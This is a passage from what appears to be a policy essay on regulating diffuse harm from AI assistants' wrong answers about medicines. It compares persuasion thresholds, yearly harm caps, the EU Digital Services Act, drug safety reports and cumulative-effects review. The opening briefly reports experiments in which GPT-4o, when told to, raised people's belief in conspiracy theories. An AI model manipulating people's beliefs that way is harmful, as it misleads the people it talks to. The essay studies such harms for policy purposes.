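A low threshold would soon include almost every model. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than ten points on a 100-point scale when told to. Such a threshold may still justify a basic safeguard for all models, but it cannot help a company decide which ones to hold back.

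A lower tier would help most against organised campaigns. Like OpenAI's old persuasion category, it would miss the medicine example. A test that caught ordinary mistakes would not measure manipulation or a dangerous ability, so there would be little reason to keep it in the same framework.

### A limit on the running total

A company could instead add up the harm from all its models over a year. A yearly floor of 50 injuries per company would catch the harm in the earlier division example, which a floor for each release missed.

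The difficulty is that nobody knows the total exactly. The invented ranges for the medicine example gave between 160 and 7,200 injuries a year. Divided equally among five companies, that is

160 ÷ 5 = 32 to 7,200 ÷ 5 = 1,440

injuries each. A company that used the low estimate would be under the floor, while one that used the high estimate would exceed it by a factor of almost 29. The rule would therefore have to specify which estimate to use. If it used the low one, companies would gain from keeping the evidence vague. If it used the high one, they would have a reason to pay for better studies, since a narrower range would usually lower the figure that counted against them.

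A running total is also a poor reason to block a particular release. The model that takes a company past the limit may be its most accurate that year, and blocking it would leave the others in use. Requiring the company to find and correct its largest source of injuries would make more sense. A regulator would still have to add up the companies' totals to detect harm from many small developers.

### Europe's duties for services with wide reach

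The Digital Services Act already imposes duties based on the number of people a service reaches. Under Articles 34 and 35, an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce "systemic risks". In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists these risks, which include negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public health and people's mental well-being. The list sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

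The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, explains that companies must assess the risks every year and before they introduce features likely to affect those risks. They must publish these assessments, along with independent audits. The Board's list of public health risks includes health content that is unintentionally false or misleading. This category fits the medicine example better than any manipulation threshold does.

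The EU's Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026), the European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but they add that many conversations involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation.

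Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure. The Act also covers a service's "related systems", and they think the chat function may well be one. In the medicine example, the duties would clearly apply if the assistant searched the web before giving a wrong answer. The duties might not apply if it gave the same answer without searching, although the user would be just as likely to take both drugs.

### How well the European duties have worked

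Under the Act, the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 and its competitor Temu €200 million a few months earlier (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Both cases concerned illegal or unsafe goods, and an unsafe toy is much easier to identify and count than a mistaken belief.

Companies have mostly described the risk of harm to public debate without measuring it. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examines reports on services including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. The companies blamed "bad actors" for most risks and paid little attention to how their own designs might cause harm. They listed many safeguards but provided no baselines, no comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and no measurable outcomes. The severity-tiered policies omit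 much the same things, even though the Act, unlike those policies, has neither a floor nor a single-incident clause. Removing those limits from a policy is therefore not enough to make a company count diffuse harm.

A recent case against TikTok is the nearest precedent for enforcement against cumulative harm. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding, published in November 2026, that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from repeatedly recommending similar videos. A series of videos about sadness or body image may harm a viewer even if each complies with TikTok's rules.

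TikTok has software meant to break up such sequences. But in its report, TikTok did not say how much repetition the software allows, and it rated the remaining risk as "Medium" partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that the software deals with permitted videos, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. An AI company could make the same mistake by citing the number of propaganda accounts it had closed as evidence that its answers about medicines were sound.

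Companies can also file annual reports for years without much improvement. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Audits do not guarantee a quick remedy either. An auditor found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

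The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, order it to change its practices, or accept binding commitments instead of a fine. Peers explains that a ban is possible only if the company refuses to remove illegal content and a court is involved. Fines, orders and commitments suit diffuse harm fairly well because they can force a correction while the service stays available.

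The Act also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, which gives outsiders a way to check companies' assessments. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Once the duties apply to OpenAI, researchers could ask for data on how often ChatGPT gives wrong answers about medicines. Whether they get it may again depend on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

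### Safety reports for medicines

Medicines regulators expect to miss some harms before approval. A trial with a few thousand patients will probably not reveal an injury that affects 1 in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting evidence once a drug is on sale. The standard EU schedule requires the manufacturer to submit a safety report every six months for the first two years of sales, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the manufacturer weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and estimates how many people have taken it. Regulators can then add a warning, restrict the drug's use, or suspend or withdraw it.

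A report is due even if no injury has occurred and no threshold has been crossed, but the interval between reports still matters. Suppose the mistake in the medicine example appears at a random time, the next report reveals it, and the company then takes two months to correct it. On average, the mistake will last for half the interval plus two months.

| Interval between reports | Average delay | Injuries before correction |
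|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 833 |
| 1 year | 8 months | 1,333 |
| 3 years | 20 months | 3,333 |

A drug stays the same from year to year, so longer intervals make sense as evidence accumulates. AI companies replace their models often, so the schedule would have to restart with each major change.

Safety monitoring of medicines has had a mixed record, and it relies partly on doctors and patients to report side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. People would probably report an even smaller share of the harms from an assistant's answers, because patients at least know which drugs they took.

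The painkiller Vioxx shows how a diffuse harm can escape such a system. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, when a randomised trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, but researchers disagreed about whether the other drug was protecting the heart.

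Regular reports on AI assistants would therefore need to include data from comparison groups as well as complaints. Regulators would also have to decide in advance how to respond to ambiguous evidence, because a company with a popular product has a strong incentive to prefer the harmless explanation.

### Cumulative effects in environmental law

American environmental law once had a rule for almost exactly this problem. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations adopted in 1978 required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. Under these regulations, cumulative impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

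Under a similar rule for AI, a company in the division example would have to consider the 40 injuries a year from the model it was about to release along with the other 1,960 from its other models and its competitors'. That would show the total, which separate assessments miss. But the company would need its competitors' figures, so a regulator would have to collect them. The rule might not prevent any injuries either, because the American law still lets an agency approve a project after properly studying the damage.

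Agencies often neglected the requirement. *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Assessments* (McCold and Holman, 1995) examined 89 of the shorter assessments that agencies use for less significant projects and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts. Full assessments were also so slow that most AI models would be obsolete before one ended. Those completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the process.

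In 2025 the United States largely abandoned the rule. The Council rescinded its regulations in April, after reminding agencies that the Act itself does not use the term "cumulative effects". In May the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to assess the effects of separate projects to drill for the oil or refine it. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far their studies should extend.

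Agencies must still consider a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, and they may choose to consider cumulative ones. But the general duty to consider cumulative effects had existed mainly in regulations, which a new administration could remove without a vote in Congress. A cumulative rule for AI would last longer if legislators wrote it into statute, and would be easier to enforce if they specified which products and harms to count.

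### Which remedy fits the medicine example?

| Remedy | Trigger | Evidence | Consequence | In the medicine example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier for manipulation | Modest ability to change beliefs | Persuasion trials | More monitoring or limits on use | Misses it, because nobody is trying to persuade |
| Limit on the running total | Estimated yearly harm from all of a company's models | Error rates, belief trials and injury rates | Correct the largest source of harm | Catches it, if the rule says which estimate to use |
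| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly risk assessment and audit | Changes to the service, or a fine | Could catch it, but companies may not measure it |
| Safety reports, as for medicines | Being on sale | Benefits, harms and number of people exposed | Warning, restriction or withdrawal | Catches it, if reports include comparison groups |
| Cumulative-effects assessment | A new release | Added harm together with everyone else's | Disclosure, but release may go ahead | Reveals the total but need not reduce it |

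A lower tier is the least suitable of these remedies for ordinary mistakes, though it may be worth having for influence campaigns. The most promising approach combines the European trigger, which is based on reach, with the evidence that medicines regulators demand. A company whose assistant passed 45 million users would have to report every six months on a published list of factual questions. The report would state how many answers were wrong, how many users believed the wrong answers, and how those users compared with similar people who had used another source. If the share of users misled exceeded an agreed limit, the company would have to correct the answers by a fixed date.

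The EU could try much of this under existing law. Liberties and EPD want the Commission to clarify which methods it expects from companies, and to use its supervisory powers where necessary. So far the European Board for Digital Services has described companies' safeguards without calling any of them good practice, which leaves companies with little official guidance on what an adequate assessment contains. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT would be a natural place to ask for error rates and comparison groups.

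The power to halt a release would stay where it is, with one possible addition. If a company repeatedly missed the date for correcting its answers, a regulator could stop it from answering questions on that subject until it corrected them. The regulator would first have to check where people would go for answers instead. In the version of the example where the alternative misleads 3% of them, even a temporary ban would injure more people than it protected.
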